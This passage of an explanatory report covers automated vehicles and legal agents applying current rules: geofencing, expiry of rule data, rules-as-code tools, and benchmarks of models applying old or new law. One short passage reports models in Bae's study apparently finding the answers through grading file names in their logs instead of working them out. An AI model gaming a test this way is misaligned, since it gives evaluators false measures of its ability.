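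A warning also works only if a pilot is there to read it. A drone that flies itself needs a rule for what to do, and the right rule depends on how recent and how serious the restriction is. Refusing to enter an active firefighting zone does little harm even if the data are an hour out of date, but it is much harder to justify staying out of a park because of a three-year-old entry in a manufacturer's database.

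### California's emergency messages to driverless fleets

Local officials in California have been able to send emergency geofencing directives since 1 July 2026. A company has two minutes from receiving the message to direct its driverless fleet out of the area, Autonomous Vehicle International reports. The company must also answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV.

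Published summaries of the rules don't make clear whether the two minutes are for the company to send its instruction or for the vehicles to get out. At 25 mph on an open road, a car covers about 0.8 miles in two minutes, so it could leave most emergency zones. But it may not be able to move at all if it is behind a fire engine on a blocked street. The first reading is easier to enforce because the company controls when it sends an instruction but doesn't control traffic.

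Sending the message to the company avoids the need for much of METR's infrastructure. Officials can contact the handful of companies directly, without a transmitter at the scene or a separate connection to each car. But the company still has to confirm that the message is genuine, since a forged one could clear a fleet out of a neighbourhood or trap it in one. The company also needs to know when the restriction ends. A car that has lost its connection to the company won't receive the instruction, so it needs some other way to recognise an emergency scene.

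The penalty for ignoring a message can be serious. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* quotes a DMV statement that violations may lead to permit restrictions or suspension.

Neither the state nor the companies appear to have published how many messages officials have sent or how quickly the vehicles left. Regulators still seem worried about driverless cars at emergency scenes. On 9 July, *NHTSA Sends Warning To Robotaxi Companies* (KFBK News Radio, 2026) reported that the federal road safety regulator had told robotaxi companies to make changes by the end of the month to stop their vehicles blocking first responders. The warning came only eight days after California's provisions took effect, so it is weak evidence of how well they work. In October, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026)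 reported on a new state rule that penalises companies whose vehicles block responders for more than 30 minutes.

Roadworks have also caused trouble. In November, California ordered the robotaxi company Waymo to stop driving on the state's freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that the company linked the stoppage to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. The cars may have lacked data about the roadworks, or had it and still misread the cones. The geofencing messages might not have helped, because they are for emergencies, and a planned lane closure needs a routine feed with start and end times.

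### Choosing an expiry period

A short expiry period limits how long a vehicle can follow an outdated rule, but it also raises the chance that a lost connection will leave the vehicle without valid rules. Developers can ease this conflict by setting how often a vehicle checks for updates separately from how long it may use its stored rules when it can't get an update.

Suppose the council changes the limit on Mill Road and releases the data on the same day. Automated vehicles make 400 trips a day there, their downloads are spread evenly over time, and they install each update immediately. If every vehicle has a working connection, the average gap is half the interval between downloads:

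| Vehicles download every | Copies expire after | Average gap | Trips at the old limit | Longest outage that no vehicle's copy will fail to outlast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 day | 0.5 days | 200 | None |
| 1 day | 7 days | 0.5 days | 200 | 6 days |
| 1 day | 28 days | 0.5 days | 200 | 27 days |
| 7 days | 7 days | 3.5 days | 1,400 | None |
| 28 days | 28 days | 14 days | 5,600 | None |

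With daily downloads, extending the expiry period from one day to seven lets disconnected vehicles use older rules but doesn't delay updates to connected ones. A six-hour failure at the distributor leaves about a quarter of the fleet without valid rules if copies expire after one day, but has no noticeable effect if they expire after seven.

Daily downloads cost more than weekly ones because each vehicle makes 365 a year instead of 52, though the files can be small if the distributor sends only the changes. Checking each update before the vehicles apply it may cost more than the downloads. If a fleet needs 14 days to install an update, copies that expire after seven days would lapse before the vehicles could use them. The fleet would have to speed up installation before adopting such a short expiry period.

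An old copy does more harm the faster the rules change. If 5 to 10% of speed limits change each year, as Kleine estimated, a week-old copy has at most about 0.1 to 0.2% of its limits wrong, and a 28-day-old copy about 0.4 to 0.8%. A copy that expired this morning is therefore nearly as good as it was yesterday. Stopping every car with an expired copy in its lane would be far more dangerous than letting it continue, and could block the emergency services.

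For lasting rules, a reasonable starting point is to download them daily and let each copy expire after about a week. When a copy expires, the vehicle should finish its trip, give more weight to signs, and not accept another passenger until it has an update. A distributor that knows a change is coming can also set the copies it issues beforehand to expire on the effective date, which forces vehicles to download the new rules then.

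Closures and emergency orders need a much shorter expiry time, because even an hour-old list may be wrong. The live channel could send a brief signed message every minute or so, even when there is nothing new. A vehicle that missed several in a row could then treat its closure list as possibly out of date, slow down, and avoid roads where roadworks are likely, while still using its week-old speed limits.

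## Publishing statutes as code

When a parliament raises the income limit for an allowance, every developer of a language-model agent that checks benefit claims has to find the amending act, work out what it changes and rewrite the calculation. The ministry that pays the allowance does the same work. Under an approach called rules as code, the government would publish an executable version of the rule alongside the text, and the developers and the ministry could all run it.

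Executable code takes the facts of a case and returns an answer, such as the amount a household should receive, whereas a D-TRO only describes a rule.

### New Zealand's three-week exercise

The name comes from a New Zealand government team. In late January 2018, according to the Service Innovation Lab's *Better Rules for Government Discovery Report*, the lab brought together staff from the tax department, the business ministry and the office that drafts legislation, plus a software developer on loan from a private company. They spent three weeks testing whether one group could write a law and its code together.

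They practised on two existing Acts. The Rates Rebate Act gives homeowners on low incomes up to $620 a year off their local property taxes. The team wrote legal text, structured English and Python code in parallel for the Act's three most important sections. The Holidays Act promises employees four weeks of paid leave a year. It was harder to code because payroll software has to calculate leave as a number, and it is unclear what a week means for someone with irregular hours. The group working on it ended up redesigning the entitlement and didn't publish its draft or code, because new policy was outside its brief.

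The lab concluded that a law is difficult to code if nobody had code in mind when drafting it, and that some laws don't suit code. According to the lab, policy staff and drafters normally write an amendment, analysts and lawyers in each organisation restate it as business rules, and developers turn those rules into software. Each translation can add an error, and the software stays out of date until someone tells its owners that the law has changed.

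The exercise covered only three sections of one small Act, so it is weak evidence that this would work for a tax code. But it did show that a programmer who finds two readings of a clause while it is still a draft can ask the drafter which one is right, rather than having to pick one after parliament has voted.

### Official code and code that others write later

*Cracking the Code*, an OECD paper by Mohun and Roberts (2020), brought the idea to governments elsewhere. Mohun and Roberts use "rules as code" mainly to mean an official coded version of the law that the government drafts alongside the text. They contrast it with the code that banks, employers and software companies have long written for their own use from the published law.

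Nearly all the legal code in use today, including most of what governments run, was written after the law it implements. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) reports that Direct File, the US tax authority's own filing system, took more than two years and $16 million to build. Volunteers and companies maintain other programs. Code written later can be just as accurate, but its users have to trust the developers' reading of the law, and each program adopts an amendment on its own date.

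An agent could use official code by downloading it or by sending the facts of each case to a government server that runs it. Updating the server would bring every agent up to date at once. However, the agent has to send people's incomes and family details to the government, and it can't decide any claims when the server is down. Downloaded code avoids both problems, but an agent will keep applying the old law if its developer forgets to update the code.

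### A benefit with dated values

OpenFisca, which began in France, is open-source software for tax and benefit rules. It keeps the numbers in a law separate from the formulas that use them and gives each number a start date, according to its *Parameters* guide.

Suppose a heating allowance pays 100 a month to households with a monthly income below 1,500, and parliament raises the limit to 1,600 from 1 July 2026. The file for the limit would look like this:

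```yaml
description: Monthly income limit for the heating allowance
unit: currency
values:
  2025-01-01:
    value: 1500
    reference: Heating Allowance Act 2024, s. 3
  2026-07-01:
    value: 1600
    reference: Heating Allowance (Amendment) Act 2026, s. 1
```

The formula contains no numbers from the law. It asks for whichever values applied in the month in question:

```python
class heating_allowance(Variable):
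    value_type = float
    entity = Household
    definition_period = MONTH

    def formula(household, period, parameters):
        income = household('income', period)
        p = parameters(period).heating_allowance
        return (income < p.income_limit) * p.amount
```

A household with an income of 1,550 gets nothing for June and 100 for July. If it applies in August for help with June's bills, it should still get nothing, because the as-of date is the month the claim covers. An agent that always passes today's date will apply the new limit to old months.

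If the government publishes the code before the law takes effect, an agent can install the file early and switch to it on the start date, as with a speed limit. There is then no gap between the law changing and the agent applying the change.

### New amounts, new conditions and backdated changes

Updating an amount takes one new entry in the file and no change to the formula. A tester should check incomes just below and exactly at each limit, in the months on either side of the change. Here that means 1,499, 1,500, 1,599 and 1,600 in both June and July. Every test for a month before the change should still give the same result.

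The main risk is that nobody enters the new value when the law changes. OpenFisca carries the last value forward indefinitely, so a tax rate entered for 2017 still applies in 2022. The file looks the same whether parliament has left the rate alone or the maintainers have missed a change. An expiry date like METR's would help too, because someone would have to confirm each value by that date.

A new condition takes more work. Suppose that from 1 January 2027 the allowance excludes households with savings above 10,000. The programmer adds a savings limit to the files and a second formula to the same variable:

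```python
    def formula_2027(household, period, parameters):
        income = household('income', period)
        savings = household('savings', period)
        p = parameters(period).heating_allowance
        return ((income < p.income_limit)
                * (savings <= p.savings_limit) * p.amount)
```

OpenFisca uses the old formula up to 31 December 2026 and the new one from the next day, so anyone can still recalculate an old claim.

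The agents that use the code have to change too, because they must now ask people about their savings. An agent that doesn't ask will send no figure, and OpenFisca normally treats a missing number as zero. Every household then passes the savings test, so the agent is still applying the old rule even though it has the latest code. The publisher can prevent this by making the software reject any claim for 2027 that has no savings figure.

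New formulas can also be wrong. OpenFisca's guide to changing legislation has a sample formula that should exempt the first 1,000 of a salary from a 30% tax, but it uses a minimum where it needs a maximum. Someone earning 3,000 should pay 600 but would pay nothing, and someone earning 500 would have a tax bill of minus 150. OpenFisca lets programmers write tests that give a month, inputs and the expected result. A test with a salary of 3,000 would expose the mistake, but one with a salary of exactly 1,000 would miss it because the tax is zero under either formula.

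A backdated change looks as simple to encode as a new amount. Suppose that on 31 March 2027 parliament raises the income limit to 1,700 with effect from 1 October 2026. Adding one entry makes the code correct for the whole period. A household with an income of 1,650 and few savings now qualifies for the six months from October to March, so the government owes it 600.

But the household won't get the money unless someone reruns the claims that agents refused during those months. Any other benefit that depends on this one also has to be recalculated. Some old tests will now fail because their expected result is a refusal, and a person has to decide which failures are correct. Faster delivery doesn't help here, since even an agent that updates on 31 March has a gap of 181 days.

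The edit also hides the earlier law. The file now gives 1,700 for December, although an official deciding a claim that month had to use 1,600. To judge whether a past refusal was a mistake, an auditor needs to know when each value entered the file as well as when it took effect. Ordinary version control records this, as long as the agent logs which version it used for each decision.

For all of these changes, it helps to run the old and new rules on the same households and list every result that differs. OpenFisca supports this by applying a reform to a copy of the system and leaving the original intact.

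### Transitional provisions

Amending laws often let some people keep their old legal status temporarily. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, measured how much this matters in South Korea, where a firm's tax and finance benefits can depend on whether it counts as a small or medium enterprise. Bae coded the rules and compared the results with 10,901 annual statements in which listed companies reported their own status.

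Korea replaced its test for these firms in 2015, but a transitional provision let those that had qualified under the old test keep their status until 31 March 2018. Adding that provision to the code raised its agreement with the companies' statements for 2015 to 2017 from 83–86% to 89–90%. Changes in the revenue ceilings mattered less, since only 3.5% of the decisions about firms' size changed when Bae applied the 2025 ceilings to the whole period from 2015 to 2023.

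A team that updated every number on time but skipped the transitional provision would therefore have misclassified firms for three years. Such a provision is easy to miss because Korea's official consolidated text keeps every past transitional provision at the end, including expired ones, and readers have to work out which still apply.

Bae's comparison with US income tax shows the opposite pattern, because the amounts there change every year. The US tax authority issues them in the autumn before the year they govern, so software that picks the most recently published document will use next year's amounts for the last months of this year. Being a year out matters, because calculating with the previous year's law changed the tax by at least 1% on half of Bae's test returns.

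### How Catala handles exceptions

Statutes tend to give a general rule and then add exceptions, sometimes many pages later. In an ordinary programming language, the programmer usually merges the rule and its exceptions into one long condition that no longer resembles the statute. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a language that keeps them separate. The programmer writes the code for each paragraph of the law next to that paragraph.

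If the heating allowance has a higher income limit for households with a disabled member, the Catala code might look like this:

```catala
scope HeatingAllowance:
  label general_rule
  definition income_limit equals $1,600

scope HeatingAllowance:
  exception general_rule
  definition income_limit
    under condition household.has_disabled_member
    consequence equals $1,900
```

Now suppose an amendment sets a limit of 2,000 for households on remote islands. The programmer adds a third block beside the new paragraph without changing the other two. Both exceptions apply to a remote island household that has a disabled member, and the amendment may not specify which takes precedence. Catala reports a conflict unless the programmer has given one of them priority. An ordinary chain of conditions would apply whichever exception the programmer put first, and perhaps nobody would notice that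 the law had left the question open.

*Machina Pauliana* (2026), a study of Dutch insolvency law, describes the usual practice, in which a programmer and a lawyer write Catala code together. The first version takes a lot of work this way, but updating it after an amendment should take less, because the code that needs revising is next to the legal text that changed.

France's public finance administration has used Catala to code parts of its tax law, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). Researchers have also used Catala to code French family benefits. Bae reports that their results matched those of the official simulator and revealed a rule that OpenFisca had left out. Coding the same law twice, independently, is a good way to find such omissions.

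### Running services and trials

France has the most code in use, though its programmers write it after the law is written. The tax administration has long calculated income tax with its own software, which lawyers test with private sample cases. Bae reports that Mlang, a new compiler researchers built for that software, passed all 476 usable cases for 2018. The Dutch tax administration writes rules in Regelspraak, a restricted form of Dutch that computers can execute.

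New Zealand followed its 2018 exercise with two tools, one that shows parents what financial help they can get and one that calculates rates rebates. Its accident compensation agency then tried the method and found it valuable, according to the Service Innovation Lab's *Legislation as code*. But the country doesn't appear to routinely publish code with its new Acts.

Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since 2018, meaning drafters must make rules clear enough for digital administration. This makes laws easier to turn into code, but the government doesn't have to publish any code.

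Most other efforts are experimental. In 2020, Mohun and Roberts listed trials in Australia, Canada, Germany and Jersey. That same year, the Australian state of New South Wales published a coded version of its rules on community gaming, such as raffles. It is hard to find evidence that these projects have grown into services covering a substantial part of the law.

Germany's federal and state digital ministers have agreed to try this on a larger scale, in a three-year trial called "Law as Code". It should start in early 2027 and will involve federal, state and local government (Hesse, 2026, *Gesetze als Programmcode*).

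In 2020, Mohun and Roberts knew of no government that had adopted rules as code on a large scale. They also thought it was still unsettled what legal status the code should have and how governments should manage its versions and correct errors. An agent developer in late 2026 still can't count on finding official code for a given statute and will usually have to write or buy it.

### Language models as programmers

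Language models could make that much cheaper. Han and colleagues had seven models turn US tax forms and their instructions into programs, with one small function for each box on the form. They ran each program on sample returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program, and had the model fix the errors. The model either revised the whole program ("self-debugging") or rewrote only the functions for boxes where the researchers had found wrong values ("targeted repair"). They then tested the programs on different returns written by accountants.

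| Model | Correct returns, first attempt | After self-debugging | After targeted repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.5% | 75% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 37.5% | 95% |
| Qwen 3.6 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures are for tax year 2025. When GPT-6 worked out the returns itself instead of writing a program, it got only 38% right, or 66% with web search. An agent that handles many similar cases is therefore much better off reusing tested code that a model wrote once than asking the model about each case.

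Self-debugging doesn't always help. On the 2024 forms, GPT-6's first attempt was perfect, but its score fell to 86.3% after self-debugging. A developer should keep every version and use the one that does best on cases the model hasn't seen.

A program with a perfect score can also still contain errors, because the accountants' returns ran only about 73% of the programs' branches. Han and colleagues therefore took 50 functions written by Claude Opus 5.5 and tried to prove that each would always give the same result as a reference version. They succeeded for 43. Of the other seven, six contained mistakes by the model, and one exposed a mistake in the reference, which used a figure of $400,000 for widowed taxpayers instead of the $200,000 in the instructions.

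Tax forms are an easy case because officials have already interpreted the statute and included the year's amendments. Statutes are harder to test because they come without worked examples. Some studies check only whether the code is well formed, but well-formed code can still compute the wrong tax. *Closing the Loop* (2026) cites an experiment in which 88.8% of the Catala code that GPT-4.1 wrote for French tax law was valid.

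Models may also find the answers instead of working them out. Bae discarded a first round of model-written rules because the names of grading files appeared in 33 of 78 logs. In that round, models given no legal text named the correct revenue ceiling every time. After Bae isolated them from the project's files, they did so 60% of the time.

### Merging amendments into the text

Before anyone can code an amended statute, they need its current wording. Parliaments usually pass instructions such as "replace 3,000 with 5,000", and someone has to work them into the existing law to produce a consolidated text, which can take a long time. *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* (Prior, Hof and colleagues, 2025) reports that a German data protection amendment that took effect on 14 May 2024 was still missing from the government's online text on 30 July 2025. It also describes how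 a court banned evening matches at Freiburg's new football stadium in 2019 because it relied on noise limits that a new regulation had replaced two years earlier.

Prior and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini apply 908 amendments to four major German codes. The result matched the official text exactly for 50% of single amendments. It also matched for 21% of 117 chains, in which the model applied an average of 2.8 amendments in sequence. If each step independently had a 50% chance of success, about 15% of the chains would have matched, so errors in single steps are roughly enough to explain the low figure for chains.

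A misplaced comma is enough to fail an exact-match test. But when a legal expert reviewed 100 of the inexact results, 36 changed the substance of the section and 12 were more serious, a category that includes turning "may" into "must". If that sample is typical, about a quarter of all single amendments came out with a significant legal error. Software measures of text similarity still scored the results at 93–99%, so they are nearly useless as a safety check. Once found, most of the errors would take only a sentence or two to fix.

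GPT-4.1-mini was a small model even in 2025, and current models would probably do better. But some of the errors arose because the researchers had to extract the amendments from multi-column PDFs, which damaged the text, especially for the income tax code. Only 30% of the tax code's single amendments matched, compared with 76% for the criminal code. The researchers also left out five official gazettes with backdated amendments, because the online text they used for comparison doesn't show such changes.

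Earlier projects in other countries suggest that accuracy depends heavily on the format of the source. Prior and colleagues cite a 2008 Japanese system that reached 99.47% accuracy on well-structured files with only sixteen text patterns. A similar Greek system reached 37.1% on inconsistent PDFs before manual corrections. *Algorithm for Automatic Legislative Text Consolidation* (Etcheverry, 2025) reports a success rate above 63% for a language model on a difficult French bill. Governments would probably improve accuracy more by publishing amendments as structured instructions than developers would by switching to a better model.

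Even a simple list of which provision replaced which can be unreliable if a model compiles it. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) had an AI system extract such a list from Indian rules on rooftop solar power. Reviewers checked a random sample of 34 entries and judged that five recorded no change at all.

### Who gets to interpret the law

The main objection to rules as code is constitutional. Scoop's *Legislation Should Not Be Code, But Law As Code Is The Future* covers a report in which a group of New Zealand legal researchers warned that passing laws as code would undermine the separation of powers. Courts normally decide what a statute means when people dispute it. If the code is the law, the officials who write it have already decided what it means, which shifts power from the courts to the executive.

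Korea's transitional provision required such a choice. When firms lost their protected status in March 2018, it was unclear whether they then qualified for the three-year grace period that other growing firms get. Bae found no court decision or official guidance on this, but a program has to return an answer, and Bae coded the reading without a grace period. Where the two readings gave different results, the companies' statements supported Bae's reading in 130 cases and the other reading in 59. This is evidence of what firms did, but a court could still decide that most of them were wrong.

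One reply from supporters of rules as code is to code only calculations, which leaves fewer questions for a court. This helps, but even a simple income limit depends on what counts as income and who belongs to the household. Another reply is to publish the interpretation along with the code. Private software already contains interpretations that nobody outside the company can see, and a person refused a benefit can challenge an interpretation more easily if it is public.

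The strongest reply is to keep the statute's text supreme, so that a court can overrule the code. The New Zealand researchers object to enacting code but support using it as a tool. If a court rejects the official reading, the effect is much like that of a backdated amendment. The publisher corrects the formula, and someone reruns the affected cases. The drawback is that an agent can follow the official code exactly and still get the law wrong, as a vehicle can with a D-TRO.

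Together these replies deal with the constitutional problem for most calculations, but a misreading in official code still reaches everyone at once, and few people will check the text when the government's own program has given them an answer. If twenty companies code a law separately, a misreading by one of them affects only its own users. Governments should therefore welcome independent versions and regularly compare results with them.

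### Which rules suit code

Rules as code works best for rules that depend on amounts, dates and recorded facts, and that agents apply many times. Tax, benefits, payroll and licence fees are good candidates. Mohun and Roberts similarly recommend it for prescriptive rules that are used frequently. Legislatures also adjust these rules most often, so faster updates help most there.

Publishing statutes as code works badly for duties of reasonable care. A delivery robot must not endanger pedestrians, but how much room it should leave depends on the width of the pavement, the weather and whether the person has seen it. An engineer can program a minimum distance of one metre as a design decision, but keeping to it doesn't prove that the robot took reasonable care.

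Duties like this can also change without an amendment. German health insurers can stop a hospital from performing certain operations if they have "justified substantial doubts" that it will do enough of them each year. Bae examined four years of these decisions and found that the share of hospital sites below the minimum that were still allowed to perform the operations rose from 34% to 64%, as insurers applied the standard differently from year to year. A developer watching only for new legal texts would have missed much of that change.

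Many laws combine fixed rules with terms that call for judgement. An allowance, for example, might have a fixed income limit and an exception for "exceptional hardship". Code can check the income and calculate the payment, while a person, or a language model under supervision, decides whether the hardship is exceptional and records the reasons. *Machina Pauliana* applies this division to a rule that lets creditors undo certain transactions made before a bankruptcy. It encodes the legal structure by hand in Catala and uses a language model only to supply the inputs that call for judgement, with explanations drawn from case law. Maintainers can update and test the code when parliament changes the structure, but they also have to update the case law the model consults when courts change what a vague term means.

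## Making a language model apply the law in force

Where no official code exists, an agent handling legal questions has to work from the text of the law or from what a language model learned in training. The model can pick the wrong version of a rule in two opposite ways.

A language model may apply a superseded rule because the amendment came after its knowledge cutoff, much as a car might follow last month's speed limit. It may also make the opposite error and apply the newest rule to events that an older one governs. A legal agent therefore has to keep old rules, whereas a car can delete an old speed limit once the new one starts. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) gives the example of France's standard corporate tax rate, which fell in steps from 33⅓% in 2018 to 25% in 2022. An agent checking a 2018 return still needs the 2018 rate.

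Fixing one error can make the other worse. Telling the model to always use the latest version of the law helps with recent amendments but leads it to the wrong answer for the 2018 return.

### A tenant's objection by email

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests language models on a case in which a German landlord gives a tenant notice on 10 February 2025. The tenant can't find another flat and emails an objection on 20 February, explaining the hardship. The landlord rejects the objection because it isn't a letter with a handwritten signature.

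The answer depends on section 574b of the German Civil Code. Until the end of 2024, the section required written form, meaning a handwritten signature, so the landlord would have been right. The legal publisher Haufe explains that the Fourth Bureaucracy Relief Act relaxed this to text form from 1 January 2025. Text form requires only a readable message that names the sender and that the recipient can keep, so the email is enough and the objection is valid.

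A model whose training ended in autumn 2024 will probably answer that the landlord is right. The government published the act in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2024), Germany's law gazette, on 29 October 2024, so the model's training data may include it, but the data will contain far more leases and guides that call for a signed letter. If everything had happened two months earlier, the landlord would have been right, and a model that always used the newest text would have given the wrong answer.

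### How the German team built its questions

Prior also led the 2025 study that tested how well a model merges amendments into German codes. For the new study, the team took dated versions of six federal statutes, on subjects from criminal procedure to building. Software picked sections at random, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview checked whether the change between two versions was substantive. If it was, Gemini wrote a case that took place on a particular date and whose answer depended on the change.

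Two senior law students and a qualified lawyer reviewed all 697 questions and kept 312. They rejected questions where the change was only editorial, where both versions gave the same result, or where Gemini's answer contained legal errors. Anyone testing an agent on model-written questions will probably have to discard many of them.

The 312 questions fall into three groups:

- **Later amendments (115 questions).** The answer depends on a version that took effect after 1 November 2024, as with the tenant's email.
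- **One older provision (113 questions).** In one case, a police officer orders a blood sample from a driver on 3 March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. This was unlawful at the time, but since 24 August 2017 the police have been able to order samples themselves for some traffic offences.
- **Several provisions, at least one of them in an older version (84 questions).** In one case, an auditor's negligence in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The law then capped the auditor's liability at €1 million. Under the current cap of €1.5 million, the company would recover everything.

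The team tried the model unaided, with web search, and with two kinds of retrieval filtered by date. For both kinds, software found the date in the question and discarded every version not in force on that day, while the model named the statute that applied. One kind then searched the remaining text for passages close in meaning to the question. The other showed the model the statute's table of contents and let it choose sections.

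For the later amendments, the team tested ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, because their training data ended before the changes. Gemini 3 Flash Preview graded the answers. A legal expert independently graded 192 of them, and the expert's scores correlated closely with Gemini's (0.85).

| Way of answering | ChatGPT-5.1: right outcome | ChatGPT-5.1: fully correct reasoning | Claude Sonnet 3.7: right outcome | Claude Sonnet 3.7: fully correct reasoning |
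|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 40% | 0% | 24% | 0% |
| Web search | 47% | 3% | 63% | 17% |
| Dated retrieval, table of contents | 83% | 46% | 83% | 50% |
| Dated retrieval, similar passages | 83% | 50% | 87% | 51% |

### Why 0% matters more than 40%

Many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, such as lawful or unlawful, so guessing would get about half of those right. A model can therefore reach the right outcome without knowing the law. For instance, it might correctly decide that the tenant's objection is valid but wrongly give the landlord's delay in rejecting it as the reason. The tenant could not use that reasoning to defend the answer in court.

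Both unaided models did worse than a coin toss would on a yes-or-no question. The team chose cases in which the old rule leads to the wrong result, so a model that applies the old rule carefully will usually fail. The 0% figure means that neither model ever got from the amended rule to the answer without a mistake. Some arguments still earned partial credit, but the average scores for reasoning and for using the right version were only 0.08 to 0.21 out of 1.

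The models also rarely flagged that their information might be out of date. Their instructions included a sentence to use when they lacked the information to answer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 used it for 22 of the 115 questions, and ChatGPT-5.1 never used it.

Dated retrieval roughly doubled ChatGPT-5.1's share of correct outcomes and more than tripled Claude's. Even so, only about half the answers had fully correct reasoning. That is probably good enough for a lawyer who checks the cited section, but not for an agent that rejects a tenant's objection without human review.

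### Older law is hard even for models that know the new law

The team gave the other two groups of questions to ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. On the questions about one older provision, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome in 35% of cases unaided, 64% with web search and about 80% with dated retrieval. ChatGPT-5.2 scored 50% unaided, 47% with web search and 73% with dated retrieval. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 37% unaided and only 44 to 50% with dated retrieval, so dated retrieval doesn't make up for every weakness in the model.

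Web search worked much better for questions set after October 2014, where answers scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than answers to questions set earlier. With the other methods, the difference was small. Search engines probably rank pages about the current law higher, which is a problem when the question is about a case from 2009.

Prior and colleagues consider their evidence mixed on whether the models themselves are biased towards new law, but a much larger Chinese study found a strong bias.

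### Chinese cases under the old and new civil law

China's Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2021 and replaced separate statutes on contracts, property, marriage and other subjects. Courts still apply those older statutes to many events that happened before that date. For example, the older law would normally govern a debt guarantee made in 2016, even if a court decided the dispute in 2023.

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents TALD-Bench, a benchmark built from 51,956 civil judgments issued between 2022 and 2024. Courts decided half of the cases under the old statutes and half under the Code. The benchmark gives a model the facts and the plaintiff's claims, but not the court's reasoning, and the model has to name the provisions that apply.

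The score is the number of provisions the model names correctly, in the right version, divided by all the provisions that either the model or the court named. If the court cited three provisions and the model names four, two of which match, the score is 2 out of 5, or 40%. The researchers tested nine models on repeated samples of 100 cases from each half. They later ran the same test on some newer models, two of which appear at the bottom of this table:

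| Model | Old law governs | New law governs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 23.7% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 14.8% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.5% | 84.3% |
| LegalOne-8B | 9.3% | 80.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.2% | 74.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 8.0% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-80B | 2.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.4% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, medium effort | 41.0% | 68.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 32.3% | 71.7% |

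For the original nine models, between 69% and 94% of the errors came from applying the Civil Code where an older statute governed. The reverse error never made up more than 14%. Claude Opus improved greatly between versions 4.6 and 5.5, but it still scores less than half as high on old-law cases as on new-law cases. There appear to be no results yet for GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5.1, which researchers have tried on tax forms.

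A company that tested its agent only on recent events would see scores of 70% or more and might never notice the problem. Half of the benchmark's cases deliberately fall under the old law, so an agent that mostly handles current claims would make this error less often than in the benchmark, while one that handles inheritance or old debts might make it constantly.

### The models know more than they use

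The models seem to know the old statutes, so ignorance of them is probably not the explanation. Huang and colleagues showed the models the text of a provision and asked whether it came from the Code or from its predecessor, and the models answered 88 to 100% of these questions correctly. They also got more than 80% right on the rules for choosing between old and new law.

Those questions were multiple choice, which makes them easier. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) required models to name the version of a Chinese statute in force on a given date, without answer options. Gemini 3 Flash did best, at 61%, and GPT-5.4 scored 60%. When GPT-5.4, in its thinking mode, was given the version and only had to say whether it was in force, it scored 91%. Missing knowledge is therefore part of the problem for statutes in general, though it can't explain most of the errors about a law as well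 known as the Civil Code.

Short hints helped more than extra thinking time did. A weak hint reminded the model to consider when events happened and whether the law applied retroactively. A strong hint added that new law normally doesn't govern earlier events, and listed the exceptions. These are some of the scores on old-law cases:

| Model | No hint | Weak hint | Strong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
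| GPT-5.4, medium effort | 19.6% | 47.2% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium effort | 13.1% | 50.3% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3-80B, thinking | 2.8% | 38.6% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum effort | 1.4% | 11.3% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, no thinking | 29.2% | 26.4% | 16.4% |

The weak hint doesn't tell the model which law to choose, so most of these models could evidently do better but weren't checking which law applied. In four models that the researchers ran themselves, the hints also made the model less certain of its next word when discussing versions of the law, which fits the idea that it had been settling on the Code too quickly.

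A reminder like this takes almost no effort to add, and developers should probably include one. But the hint experiments used only cases governed by the old law. A hint that makes a model less likely to apply new law could lower its score on cases the new law governs, so developers should test both kinds of case before relying on it.

In common-law systems, a court can also change the law by overruling a precedent, without any change to a statute. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) tested models on US Supreme Court cases and found that they did worse on older ones.

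### Training a search agent to use dates

A search agent writes its own queries, reads the results and searches again if necessary. It can find old law if it puts a date in the query, but most agents seldom do. In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to include dates more often.

The model was trained on 3,584 Chinese legal questions, more than half of which mentioned a year. It got a reward when its final answer was right and in the required format. It got no reward for writing dates into its queries, but learned to do so because dated queries led to better answers. On the test questions similar to its training questions, the trained agent, LegalSearch-R1, wrote 502 dated queries. Other agents built on the same model wrote between 97 and 227.

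The agent could search the web or a store of 16 Chinese statutes that held every past version of each article, with its start and end dates. For each query to the store, a language model extracted the date, and software removed the articles that were not in force then. Three searches ranked what was left, by exact keywords, by meaning and by shared words. The software combined the rankings like this:

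score = 3 ÷ (60 + keyword rank) + 2 ÷ (60 + meaning rank) + 1 ÷ (60 + shared-word rank)

This formula also shows that ranking alone can't reliably separate two versions of an article, which is why the filter has to come first. The versions often differ by a single number, so they rank next to each other in every search. If the wrong version comes first in all three searches and the right one second, they score 0.098 and 0.097.

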